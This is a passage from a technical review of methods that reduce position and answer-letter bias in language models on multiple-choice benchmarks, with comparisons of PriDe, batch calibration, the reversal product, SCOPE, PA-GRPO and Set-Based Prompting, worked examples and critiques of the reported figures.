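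For Llama-3, most of the bias disappeared when the team used the model's written answer instead of its letter probabilities. They counted the option that shared the most words with the written answer as the model's choice.

| Llama-3-8B | ARC | MMLU-Redux | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, unchanged | 52.3% (0.494) | 41.8% (0.589) | 65.4% (0.095) |
| Probabilities, both remedies | 65.3% (0.124) | 48.3% (0.288) | 68.1% (0.049) |
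| Written answer, unchanged | 65.7% (0.007) | 51.9% (0.034) | 69.9% (0.003) |
| Written answer, extra option | 66.9% (0.007) | 52.6% (0.033) | 71.3% (0.003) |

On all three benchmarks, the unchanged model's written answers were more accurate than the answers taken from the repaired model's probabilities, and they followed the answer key more closely. For this model, then, the two remedies together helped less than simply using the written answers. The other two models don't show this pattern. For example, Mistral's accuracy on ARC was 67.4% from the probabilities and 55.2% from the text.

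Choi and colleagues' method of computing probabilities may have added to Llama-3's bias. Models have two tokens for each letter, one with a space before it and one without, and the team added the raw scores of the two. Adding raw scores is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If the two versions of A have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.001, and those of B have 0.3 and 0.004, A is clearly the model's answer, with a total of 0.601 against 0.304. But the products are 0.0006 for A and 0.0012 for B, so this method chooses B because of a difference between two tokens that the model would almost never output.

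The extra option also helped some commercial models. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.4% on ARC and from 36.4% to 47.0% on CSQA, but fell slightly on MMLU-Redux. The stronger Claude 3 Sonnet gained 0.7 points on ARC and 2.1 on CSQA and lost 0.3 on MMLU-Redux. These are 2024 models. The results come from one ordering of each question, so they don't show whether the models changed their answers less often when the options were reordered.

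### Hidden-state channels that track position

GPT-2's edited vectors and the pruned rows concern the letter scores. A preference for a position must depend on something that varies along the prompt. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found a simple candidate in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*. A channel is one of the several thousand numbers in a hidden state, at the same index for every token. In the models they examined, certain channels rise or fall steadily from the beginning of a text to its end.

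They were studying long prompts, in which models often overlook information in the middle. In their main experiment, Mistral-7B received a list of random keys, each paired with a random value, and had to give the value for one key. They changed the causal mask in the early layers so that the tokens of the target pair could no longer attend to the pairs before it. This should make the network process the target more like the first pair in the list.

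Attention to the target rose in layers 15 to 20, and the model found the right value more often, wherever the pair was. The researchers hadn't changed the mask or the position encoding in those layers, so the information about position must have reached the layers through the hidden states. This supports the mathematical analyses in which the mask alone creates a positional bias. Hidden states also carry information about position in a small model without any position encoding.

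Yu and colleagues search for the most useful channel in four steps:

1. They fit a smooth curve to each channel's values along the text and keep the channels that only rise or only fall in more than a quarter of the layers.
2. They rank these by smoothness, measured by the integral of the squared second derivative, and keep the ten smoothest.
3. They scale each of the ten in turn and choose the one that gives the lowest error on 100 key-and-value lists.
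4. They try several scaling factors, including zero and negative ones, and keep the best.

The search takes about ten minutes, while testing every channel of a 7-billion-parameter model would take nearly three days. It selected channel 213 in Mistral-7B and channel 2,393 in LLaMA-2-7B. To check that a single channel can affect attention, the team subtracted 0.3 from channel 213 for one pair in the middle of the list. Attention to that pair rose above attention to the first pair, even when the middle pair wasn't the target.

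### Scaling the channel

Scaling the channel everywhere made the models unstable, so Yu and colleagues use the scaled values only to compute the attention weights of the prompt's last token in the network's middle layers. All other tokens attend as before, and the information that the last token copies from them doesn't change.

Suppose the channel falls from 1.0 at the start of a long prompt to 0.2 at the end, and the last token's query multiplies it by 2. The channel adds 2.0 to the attention score of an early token and 0.4 to that of a late one. Because attention weights are exponentials of the scores, the early token gets $e^{1.6}$, or about five times, as much weight, other things being equal. A scaling factor of 0 removes this advantage, and a factor of −1 reverses it, giving the late token about five times as much weight. A negative factor can work best if other parts of the network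 also favor the beginning, as was the case for LLaMA-2-7B.

The team tested the method on the key-and-value lists and on questions with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over positions of the relevant document or pair.

| Model | Documents, unedited | Documents, scaled | Lists, unedited | Lists, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 31.3% | 40.6% | 55.6% | 63.8% |
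| Vicuna-13B | 50.2% | 52.7% | 62.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 28.0% | 34.6% | 82.3% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.5% | 60.9% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 56.8% | 58.3% | 79.6% | 92.5% |

The document results are the fairer test because the researchers chose the channel using lists like those in the last two columns. The method can also fail badly, as it did with LLaMA-2-13B, whose accuracy on the lists fell from 71.0% to 53.9%.

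Scaling the channel lowered LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from 77.6% to 63.6% when the pair was at the start of the list and raised it from 78.0% to 94.6% when the pair was at the end, which is what a shift of attention away from the beginning of the prompt should produce. On the documents, applying the scaled channel to the last token's attention alone worked better than applying it to every token's attention for Vicuna, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, but worse for LLaMA-2-7B.

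### Long documents and short lists of options

None of these tests varies the order of answer options. Yu and colleagues ran MMLU only to check for side effects. Accuracy rose from 48.2% to 48.4% for Vicuna-7B and from 60.3% to 60.4% for Mistral-7B. This stability suggests that the models kept their general ability, but it doesn't show whether their positional bias changed.

The effect may well be small on an ordinary four-option question. Options A and D may be only about 50 tokens apart. If the channel in the example above falls by 0.8 over 1,000 tokens, it differs by 0.04 between these two options, which gives A about 8% more attention than D instead of five times as much. Yu and colleagues also exclude the first 30 tokens when looking for channels, because values there are often extreme, and those tokens make up a large part of a short question's prompt.

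Scaling also does not address two other possible causes. The causal mask still gives the same option a different hidden state at each position in the list. A value vector that favors the letter A would still favor it, because the method changes only where the last token attends. The long lists in Lin and colleagues' experiments would be a better test of scaling, because the preference for early options persisted there under reversed numbering and grew with list length.

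## Trials of calibration and repeated asking

Editing a network requires access to its internals. Simpler remedies work only on its output. Calibration adjusts the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. Aggregation combines the model's answers to the same question asked several times with the options in different orders.

Warning the model about bias doesn't seem to help. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias. Its RStd, which measures how much accuracy varies across the answer letters, rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC.

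### PriDe

Zheng and colleagues' own remedy, PriDe, estimates a model's letter preference and divides it out. It assumes that a letter's probability is the product of a preference for the letter and a preference for the option beside it. In ordering $r$, the probability of letter $i$ is

$$P_r(i) = \frac{L_i \, T_{r(i)}}{Z_r}$$

where $L_i$ is the preference for the letter, $T_{r(i)}$ is the preference for the option that this ordering puts there, and $Z_r$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and averaging over the $K$ rotations gives

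$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_r \log P_r(i) = \log L_i + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \log T_j - \frac{1}{K}\sum_r \log Z_r$$

Every option appears at letter $i$ exactly once, so the second and third terms on the right are the same for every letter. Any difference between the letters must come from $L_i$. This gives the letter preference for one question without an answer key.

Running the model on every question with the answer options in every rotation would take a lot of compute. PriDe does this only for a small random sample, often 5% of the questions, and averages the letter preferences it finds. For each remaining question, it runs the model once and divides the letter probabilities by that average.

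The derivation assumes that neither preference changes with the order of the options. This is unlikely to be exactly true, because the causal mask makes an option's hidden state depend on the options before it. The estimate of $L_i$ also includes any place preference.

Zheng and colleagues tested PriDe on 20 models. With a small number of extra queries, it reduced the bias more than using the same number to average the models' answers to some of the questions over all rotations of the options. The estimated preferences were similar whether they came from 2% or 20% of the questions. Estimates from one subject area also worked on others, although accuracy fell slightly when the areas were very different, such as humanities and the school science questions in ARC.

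PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually to one of the two most probable options. This fits the earlier evidence that positional bias mainly affects uncertain answers.

### Batch calibration

In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler estimate that requires no extra queries. They average each answer label's score over a batch of unlabeled questions and subtract this average from the label's score on every question. When the scores are log probabilities, subtracting them is the same as dividing the probabilities.

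The method was developed mainly for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or negative. On multiple-choice questions with the options in their original order, a model's average probability for each letter also reflects how often that letter is correct. On the MedMCQA sample described earlier, a perfect and fully confident model would average 33.7% for A and 18.3% for D. Dividing by these averages would favor D over A by a factor of 1.84, although the model had no bias to correct.

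Ok and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over all rotations of a 5% sample, which puts every option at every letter equally often. Their version differs from PriDe mainly in averaging probabilities instead of their logarithms.

The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging their logarithms matters most for confident answers. Suppose a model prefers the letter A to B by 2:1 and the content of one option to the other by 99:1. Its probability for A is 0.995 in one ordering and 0.020 in the other. These average to 0.507, which implies a letter preference of only 1.03:1, whereas averaging the logarithms recovers 2:1. Uncertain questions therefore have more influence on the batch estimate than on PriDe's.

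### A two-option example

Suppose a model has to choose between 1917 and 1922 as the year of the BBC's first radio broadcast. It prefers 1922 to 1917 by 3:2, but it also prefers the letter A to B by 2:1. Multiplying the preferences gives these weights:

| Ordering | Weight of A | Weight of B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 at A, 1922 at B | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 | A (1917) |
| 1922 at A, 1917 at B | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 2 = 2 | A (1922) |

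The model answers A both times, so its chosen year flips. A's weights of 4 and 6 convert to probabilities of 0.57 and 0.75, and B's weights of 3 and 2 convert to 0.43 and 0.25. PriDe averages the logarithms of these probabilities, which corresponds to 0.65 for A and 0.33 for B, the correct ratio of 2:1. Dividing A's weights by 2 gives 2 and 3, and the model now chooses 1922 in both orderings.

The reversal product, which Wei and colleagues introduced, fixes the flip without estimating the letter preference. It multiplies the probabilities that each option receives in one ordering and in its reverse, then takes the option with the larger product. Here 1917 gets 0.57 × 0.25 = 0.14 and 1922 gets 0.43 × 0.75 = 0.32. Each year appears once at A and once at B, so the letter preference affects both products equally and cancels.

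The two remedies behave differently when the letter preference varies between questions. PriDe divides by an average letter preference, which may be wrong for any particular question. In the next table, the 3:2 preference for 1922 stays fixed and only this question's letter preference changes. Each cell gives the answer with 1917 at A, then with 1922 at A.

| This question's preference for A over B | No remedy | Divided by the average, 2:1 | Reversal product |
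|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 1917, 1922 | 1922, 1922 | 1922, 1922 |
| 4:1 | 1917, 1922 | 1917, 1922 | 1922, 1922 |
| 1:1 | 1922, 1922 | 1922, 1917 | 1922, 1922 |

If the model prefers A to B by 4:1 on this question, dividing by 2 leaves a 2:1 preference for A, which still outweighs the 3:2 preference for 1922. With no letter preference (1:1), the division creates a 2:1 preference for B, and an answer that was stable now changes with the order of the options. Dividing by 2 gives a stable answer to this question only if the preference for A is between 1.33:1 and 3:1.

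### Four options and their mirror images

With two options, the reversal product gives the same answer in both orderings, except in a tie, because it combines the same two queries each time. With four options, each rotation has a different reverse, so the product combines different queries for each rotation and its answer can still change.

The product may also leave part of the letter preference in place. Reversing four options swaps the ones at A and D and the ones at B and C. An option that starts at A or D therefore gets the average of the model's preferences for those two letters, and an option that starts at B or C gets the average for B and C. The table shows what remains of four possible preferences, written as amounts added to the letters' scores.

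| Preference for A, B, C, D | What remains |
|---|---|
| 3, 1, −1, −3 (falls steadily from A to D) | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 (alternates) | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 (favors the outer letters) | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| 3, −1, −1, −1 (favors only A) | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

The part of the bias that has opposite signs on A and D, and on B and C, cancels, leaving the part that is the same for both letters of a pair. A model that favors only A would therefore have a weaker preference for both A and D.

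Ok and colleagues tested this by adding known preferences to the letter scores of real models on MMLU. A preference that fell steadily or alternated from letter to letter changed none of the reversal product's answers, but a preference for the outer letters remained almost in full. PriDe largely removed all of these preferences when its estimate was updated after each addition. On average, about half of the spread between letters in the models' own preferences survives the reversal, so this is a substantial weakness of the product.

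### Averaging and voting over orderings

Using more orderings removes more of the bias. Averaging each option's probability over all four rotations places each option at every letter once. The answer is also the same whichever rotation the question starts in, because every rotation leads to the same four queries.

A majority vote across different orderings of the options counts answers instead of probabilities, so it works even when a model gives only text. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used such a vote to improve accuracy. If the set of orderings is fixed and ties are broken without regard to the option letters, voting has a flip rate of zero by construction, so Ok and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

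Counting only the answers discards the probabilities, however, which can break a tie. On the radiator question, Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations, so each option would get one vote. Over the three rotations that the model got wrong, the probabilities for heat added up to 1.20, compared with 0.68 for light and 0.56 each for solar and electrical. Heat was also the most probable option in the fourth rotation, so averaging the probabilities would give the correct answer.

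### A comparison on 41 models

Ok and colleagues compared the remedies on their 41 open models, using the ten benchmarks with at least three options per question. They again estimated the letter preferences from 5% of each benchmark's questions and tested on the rest. All the remedies used the same stored probabilities, so differences in the results can't come from different prompts or questions.

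The table gives the average proportional change in the flip rate and the skew, followed by the placement range and the share of model pairs that swapped ranks across the rotations. The last two columns give changes in percentage points. "Consistently wrong" means the model chose the same wrong option in every rotation.

| Remedy | Flip rate | Skew | Placement range | Rank reversals | Accuracy | Consistently wrong |
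|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration | −3% | −39% | 8.2 points | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Batch calibration, then product | −43% | −46% | 4.6 points | 10.5% | +2.9 | +6.8 |

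The reversal product reduced the flip rate by about two fifths, while PriDe left it unchanged. The two methods' placement ranges differed by only 1.4 points, which could be noise.

PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged because, on average, 3.5% of the questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. A question can start flipping when the average preference is wrong for it, as in the two-option example. Other causes are possible, including errors in the estimate, and Ok and colleagues don't separate them. With the product, 15.9% of the questions stopped flipping and only 0.9% started.

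PriDe can narrow the placement range without reducing flips because it spreads the changing answers more evenly over the letters. The model still changes its answer on as many questions, but its accuracy depends less on which letter is correct. This doesn't help with rank reversals, probably because a letter preference mostly averages out in a normal benchmark, and the change in a model's score between rotations depends on how many answers flip.

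Combining calibration with repeated asking gave the narrowest placement range and kept the product's lower flip rate. Using PriDe and batch calibration together added little, since both correct the same bias.

The ranking of remedies can also depend on the measure used. Ok and colleagues report that Guda and colleagues found PriDe lowered RStd on average but raised both CKLD and the Permutation Bias Metric, which tracks changes in each option's probability.

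Ok and colleagues repeated the comparison for some of the models on balanced sets of four orderings other than the four rotations, and the effects were similar. Among questions that were stable over the rotations, 14.6% flipped on another set without a remedy, compared with 4.6% with the reversal product.

### When a stable answer is wrong

The reversal product raised the share of consistently wrong answers by more than it raised accuracy. It stopped 15.9% of all questions from flipping. About 39% of those settled on a wrong option and the rest on the right one, so about 6% of all questions became consistently wrong and nearly 10% became consistently right.

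Accuracy rose by only 2.8 points because the model had already answered many of these questions correctly in some rotations. If it was right in two of four rotations, settling on one option changes its score by half a question, up if that option is right and down if it is wrong.

The product doesn't seem to create many new mistakes. In about 90% of the cases that became consistently wrong, the model had already chosen the same wrong option more often than any other across the rotations and their reverses. In about 40%, it had been wrong in every rotation and had only switched between wrong options.

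Still, if a model changes its answer when the options are reordered, that is a useful sign that it is uncertain, and combining the answers hides this. Someone who uses the answers to make decisions could keep both originals and treat any disagreement as a reason to check.

### Queries and access

The remedies also differ in how much computation they take and in what they need from the model. The table gives the average number of queries per four-option question.

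| Remedy | Queries | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration, original version | 1 | Letter probabilities for a batch of questions |
| PriDe with a 5% sample | 1.15 | Letter probabilities |
| Reversal product | 2 | Letter probabilities |
| PriDe, then product | 2.1 | Letter probabilities |
| Average over rotations | 4 | Letter probabilities |
| Majority vote | 1 per ordering | Answers only |

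PriDe averages 1.15 queries per question with four options, because it asks 5% of the questions four times and the rest once. With ten options the average would be 1.45, while averaging over all rotations would take ten queries per question.

Many commercial models don't output their probabilities. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Zheng and colleagues instead sampled 100 answers to each prompt and used each letter's share as an estimate of its probability. With this method, even PriDe takes many queries, and the estimates are rough. If the true probability is 50%, an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A letter that never appears gets an estimate of zero, which has no logarithm, so PriDe would need to substitute some small value.

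Wei and colleagues could later get the five most probable tokens from a newer version of GPT-3.5, and they tested the reversal product on six benchmarks. When they reversed the option texts, the product was 2.3 to 4.6 points more accurate than the average of the two separate orderings.

They also tried dividing each letter's probability by how often the model had chosen that letter on about 200 validation questions. This raised accuracy by less than 1.3 points on four of the benchmarks, but by 4.3 on Winogrande and 9.6 on MathQA, a set of five-option mathematics problems. The MathQA result is hard to interpret because the starting accuracy was 12.8%, well below the 20% expected from guessing, so something other than a letter preference may have been wrong.

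For models that return only text, Wei and colleagues propose a two-hop method. It first finds the letter that the model chooses most often on the validation questions. If the model answers a new question with any other letter, the method accepts the answer. Otherwise, it uses the model's answer to the reversed question.

With the option texts reversed, this changed the accuracy of PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro by between −0.2 and 1.5 points on the five benchmarks other than Winogrande. On Winogrande, all six tested models became less accurate, and PaLM 2 lost 5.8 points.

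Winogrande questions have only two options, so the method can't identify the better one when the model's choice flips with their order. Suppose the model's favorite letter is A. If it answers A in both orderings, the method takes the second answer, which is the option originally at B. If it answers B in both, the method keeps the first answer, which is also the option originally at B. The method therefore picks the option originally at B on every flipping question, regardless of content. This explains why the method doesn't help on Winogrande, but not why accuracy fell so much.

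### SCOPE: placing the correct option where the model rarely looks

*SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) uses a model's measured preference for certain positions to arrange the options instead of correcting the answers. The method requires knowing which option is correct, so it can help test a model but not answer new questions.

SCOPE first asks the model to choose between meaningless strings of letters 1,000 times and records how often it picks each position. It replaces the option letters with identical dashes, so this measures a place preference. If the model picks position $i$ with probability $p_i$, SCOPE puts the correct option there with probability

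$$q_i = \frac{1/p_i}{\sum_j 1/p_j}$$

SCOPE tends to put the correct option in the position the model is least biased toward. It also tends to move the most similar wrong option away from the correct one. If the correct option is first of four, the similar one goes last about 67% of the time. In an early test, keeping the two apart made Claude 3 Haiku choose the similar option less often, but its accuracy hardly changed.

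Jeong and colleagues argue that this placement makes models easier to compare fairly. They define the lucky rate as the probability that a model finds the correct option from its place preference alone. For $n$ options, it is

$$\sum_i p_i q_i = \frac{n}{\sum_j 1/p_j} \le \frac{1}{n}$$

Their theorem states that the lucky rate equals $1/n$, but the proof shows only that it is at most $1/n$, with equality when the model has no preference for any position. A model that picks the first of four positions 70% of the time and the others 10% each would have a lucky rate of 12.7%, against 25% for an unbiased model.

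SCOPE therefore penalizes biased models instead of putting all models on an equal footing. Suppose two models can each solve 60 of 100 questions and guess a position on the rest. Under SCOPE, the unbiased one would score about 70 and the biased one about 65. If the correct option were placed at random instead, both would have a lucky rate of exactly 25% and score about 70.

The penalty can be extreme, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU, for which Jeong and colleagues report a lucky rate of 0.4%. A rate that low is possible only if the model almost never picked some positions in the meaningless questions, and SCOPE would then have put nearly all the correct options in those positions.

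Meaningless prompts may also give a poor estimate of a model's preference on real questions. Zhou and colleagues found this problem with earlier calibration methods when models judged whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, PaLM 2 leaned towards yes, probably because the two texts matched. This is one reason batch calibration uses real questions.

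Jeong and colleagues compared SCOPE with other remedies by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet 500 CSQA questions, each five times. Their text and tables disagree on several figures, and the counts below come from the tables. The vote uses ten random orderings.

| Method | Right at least 3 times out of 5 | Right all 5 times | Wrong all 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 419 | 337 | 34 |
| SCOPE | 417 | 398 | 59 |
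| PriDe | 435 | 368 | 32 |
| Majority vote | 435 | 389 | 33 |

SCOPE made Claude's answers more consistent, but it also produced many more consistent errors. Voting gave nearly as many consistently correct answers without that increase in errors. The five repetitions used the same prompt each time, so they measure how much Claude's answers vary at random, not whether the answers would change if the options were in a different order.

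## Trials of retraining and order-independent processing

Calibration and repeated asking correct a model's answers without changing how it produces them. A developer with access to the weights can instead train the model to choose the same option in every ordering, or change how it processes the prompt so that the order of the options has no effect.

### PA-GRPO: training on groups of orderings

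Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and a scoring rule gives each one a reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* describes a version, PA-GRPO, that compares answers across different orderings of a question:

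1. It writes each four-option question in five orderings, namely the four rotations and the original order reversed.
2. The model answers each ordering eight times, which gives 40 answers.
3. Each answer earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, plus small rewards for length and format.
4. It earns another +1 if it names the option that is most common among the 40 answers, and −1 if it names a different option or if there is a tie.
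5. The method subtracts the average of all 40 rewards from each answer's reward and divides by their standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more likely.

Suppose a model always answers A on the radiator question. In ordinary GRPO, all eight answers to any one ordering would earn the same reward, so none would be above average and the model would learn nothing. PA-GRPO's rewards do differ, because the letter A labels different options in different orderings:

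| Option chosen | Answers | Correctness | Agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (right) | 8 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Light | 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Solar | 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Electrical | 16 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The average is −0.8, so training makes "heat" more likely, but it also makes "electrical" more likely. "Electrical" is the most common option only because the five orderings are unbalanced, with that option at A in both one of the rotations and the reversed order.

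With the two rewards weighted equally, a right answer in the minority always gets as much reward as a wrong answer that is the most common. Doubling the weight on agreement would favor the wrong answer. In practice, halving or doubling this weight for Llama-3.1-8B changed no score by more than 4 points.

They trained on MMLU questions and on pairs of chatbot answers, using only items on which Llama-3.1-8B had changed its choice between orderings.

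### Results over all 24 orderings

The researchers tested three models on GPQA, ARC and TinyMMLU, a small selection of MMLU questions, using all 24 orderings of every question. They measured consistency as the share of orderings in which a model picks its most common option for that question. One different answer in 24 lowers a question's consistency by only 4 points, but the question still counts as a flip.

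They compared PA-GRPO with PriDe, which divides out an average letter preference, and UniBias, which switches off biased components. They also included two methods of a different kind:

- CalibraEval learns from unlabeled questions how to adjust the output probabilities so that a model's choice stays the same when the options or their letters swap.
- PIF fine-tunes the model on wrong option texts paired with every letter and lowers the probability of those pairs. The model should learn that a wrong text is wrong whatever its letter.

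The table gives accuracy averaged over the three benchmarks, with consistency in brackets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 51.5% (63.8%) | 63.5% (74.2%) | 70.5% (81.0%) |
| PriDe | 56.6% (67.2%) | 64.8% (77.2%) | 75.0% (84.9%) |
| UniBias | 57.9% (74.2%) | 65.3% (76.5%) | 74.1% (84.7%) |
| CalibraEval | 52.8% (63.8%) | 62.4% (72.1%) | 74.1% (84.1%) |
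| PIF | 53.1% (67.3%) | 66.7% (81.8%) | 77.5% (87.5%) |
| Ordinary GRPO | 61.9% (75.2%) | 63.9% (81.4%) | 77.9% (87.9%) |
| PA-GRPO | 63.1% (77.3%) | 70.2% (86.2%) | 79.0% (88.4%) |

PA-GRPO has the highest averages for all three models, but ordinary GRPO achieves most of the same improvement. Ordinary GRPO raises Llama's consistency by 11.4 points, compared with 13.5 for PA-GRPO, and Qwen3-32B's by 6.9 points, compared with 7.4. Ordinary GRPO trains the models on the same kind of reordered questions but doesn't compare answers across orderings, so most of the benefit probably comes from practice on such questions.

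PA-GRPO's gains over the unmodified Llama also include the effect of written reasoning, because the table compares PA-GRPO's step-by-step answers with the unmodified model's direct answers. A separate test on Llama covers all four combinations of model and answer style. In MT-Bench, shown in the last column, a model judges which of two chatbot answers is better.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, three benchmarks | Consistency, three benchmarks | Consistency, MT-Bench |
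|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, direct | 51.5% | 63.8% | 25.2% |
| Unmodified, step by step | 57.2% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| PA-GRPO, direct | 61.3% | 74.0% | 85.5% |
| PA-GRPO, step by step | 63.1% | 77.3% | 88.0% |

When both versions reason step by step, PA-GRPO is 6.5 points more consistent on the three benchmarks, about half its advantage in the main comparison. The improvement on MT-Bench is still large. On the harder JudgeBench, the trained Llama changed its verdict on 41.7% of pairs when the two answers were swapped, slightly more often than with PIF.

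Some of the published figures can't be right. A model can't pick the right option in more orderings than it picks its most common option, so accuracy can't exceed consistency. Yet for Llama with CalibraEval on ARC, the paper gives an accuracy of 74.4% and a consistency of 71.0%. It also gives ordinary GRPO an accuracy of 56.6% on TinyMMLU for Qwen3-8B, but the other scores for ordinary GRPO imply at least 59.7%. PA-GRPO's lead in accuracy for that model is therefore probably smaller than reported.

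### Changing only the letters or only the order

The tests described earlier, which changed the letters and the order separately, used this trained Llama. It was less consistent when the order changed than when the letters did on six of seven benchmarks. The differences were small on the three exam benchmarks. On TinyMMLU, for example, consistency was 80.5% when only the order changed and 83.8% when only the letters did.

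Accuracy fell more clearly, from 89.3% on ARC with ordinary reordering to about 81% in both separate tests. On GPQA, it fell from 32.1% to 22.0% when only the letters changed, below the 25% expected from guessing. This fits the earlier suggestion that the training helped mainly with ordinary reordering. But the researchers don't report these tests for the unmodified Llama, so its accuracy may also fall when the letters are out of sequence.

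### Fine-tuning without an answer key

PA-GRPO needs to know the correct answers. Guda and colleagues fine-tune a model on a version of their Permutation Bias Metric, which measures how much each option's probability varies across orderings and needs no answer key. Their training loss is

$$\sum_\pi \sum_i \left(\log P_\pi(o_i) - \log \bar P(o_i)\right)^2 + \lambda H$$

where $P_\pi(o_i)$ is the probability of option $i$ in ordering $\pi$, $\bar P(o_i)$ is its average over the orderings and $H$ is the total entropy of the probabilities. The first term alone would be zero if the model gave every option 25% in every ordering. The entropy term penalizes that kind of indecision. Neither term depends on which option is right, so a model could reach a low loss by always choosing the same wrong option.

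They train with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to some of the weight matrices. They use the lowest possible rank, one, so each correction is the product of one column and one row. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Across three models with about 3 billion parameters and four benchmarks, the bias metric fell by 59% on average. The share of choices that differed between the original and reversed orders fell by 53%, and accuracy rose by 20% in relative terms. CKLD, which compares the model's letters with those of the correct answers, got worse by 93%. The averages hide very different results, as the figures for Llama-3.2-3B show:

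| Benchmark | Accuracy | Bias metric | Choices changed by reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| QASC (school science, 8 options) | 48.9% → 95.1% | 0.0046 → 0.0026 | 65.4% → 12.6% |
| ARC | 51.8% → 53.4% | 0.0091 → 0.0034 | 51.7% → 13.7% |
| TeleQnA (telecommunications) | 45.4% → 38.3% | 0.0053 → 0.0002 | 55.7% → 33.1% |
| MedMCQA | 37.0% → 32.1% | 0.0167 → 0.0000 | 81.3% → 21.2% |

On MedMCQA, the bias metric fell to 0.0000, yet reversing the options still changed 21.2% of the model's answers. This is possible only if the leading options had almost equal probabilities on those questions. Apparently the model no longer gave one option a clearly higher probability, which the entropy term should prevent.

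It is also unclear whether the training carries over to other benchmarks. According to the paper's summary, training Llama on TeleQnA raised its accuracy on the other three by 28% on average, but the detailed results show lower accuracy on all three. On QASC, accuracy fell from 48.9% to 13.7%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, and reversal changed 99.5% of the choices. The bias metric still improved, from 0.0046 to 0.0012.

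### Voting with shared computation

Guda and colleagues also make it cheaper to average a model's probabilities over many orderings. Because of the causal mask, the question's keys and values are the same in every ordering of the options that follow it. Their method, BaQCKV, computes these once and reuses them. For $k$ orderings of a question with $|Q|$ tokens and options with $|O|$ tokens in total, the number of tokens to process falls from

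$$k\,(|Q| + |O|) \quad \text{to} \quad |Q| + k\,|O|$$

With 60 tokens in the question and 40 in the options, 24 orderings would take 1,020 tokens instead of 2,400, and the four rotations would take 220 instead of 400. The saving is largest when a long passage comes before the options.

In the paper's tests, the method saved 36% to 55% of the tokens and 84% to 95% of the running time. The paper also claims token savings of over 90%, which its results don't support. Processing the orderings together in a batch probably explains why the method saved more time than tokens.

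Averaging across option orderings raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on QASC from 73.7% to 94.7% but lowered Phi-2's accuracy on ARC from 55.2% to 45.5%. QASC's eight options can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and the team used at most 24 of them, so the averaged answer may still depend on which orderings they chose.

### Set-Based Prompting

A model can also process the options in a way that makes their order irrelevant, so that one query is enough. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, achieve this by changing two things while the model runs:

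- The mask stops each option's tokens from drawing on any other option. They can still draw on the question and on earlier tokens of the same option.
- The position numbers start again for each option. If the question takes up positions 1 to 20, every option starts at 21, and the text after the options continues from the end of the longest one.

An attention head sums contributions from the tokens it can attend to, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. Each contribution depends only on the tokens' hidden states, their position numbers and the mask. Swapping two options changes none of these, so the first layer's output stays the same, and so does the output of every later layer.

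Both changes are necessary for the guarantee. In tests on 20 MMLU subjects, changing the mask alone reduced the variation between two orderings much more than changing the position numbers alone, though the effect differed by model.

The guarantee of order independence doesn't cover options labeled with letters. The team printed the options in quotation marks without letters and scored each one by the probability of its text. Numbering the options improved accuracy but broke the guarantee, because an option's number depends on its place in the list.

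Set-Based Prompting was tested on CSQA and MMLU with models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Each model's accuracy with the method was compared with the range between its worst and best accuracy over two ordinary orderings. On CSQA, every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct scored within its range.

This test is lenient, because a method can fall below the average accuracy of the two orderings by half the width of the range and still pass. In a more informative comparison, with all 24 orderings of the answer options in MMLU, the Llama 2 models using the method scored within or above the middle half of their scores across the orderings, but Llama 3 did only as well as in its worst ordering.

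The method needs slightly less computation than usual, so its main drawback is lower accuracy. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because the model loses information by processing each option without the others, and because the altered inputs are unlike anything in its training.

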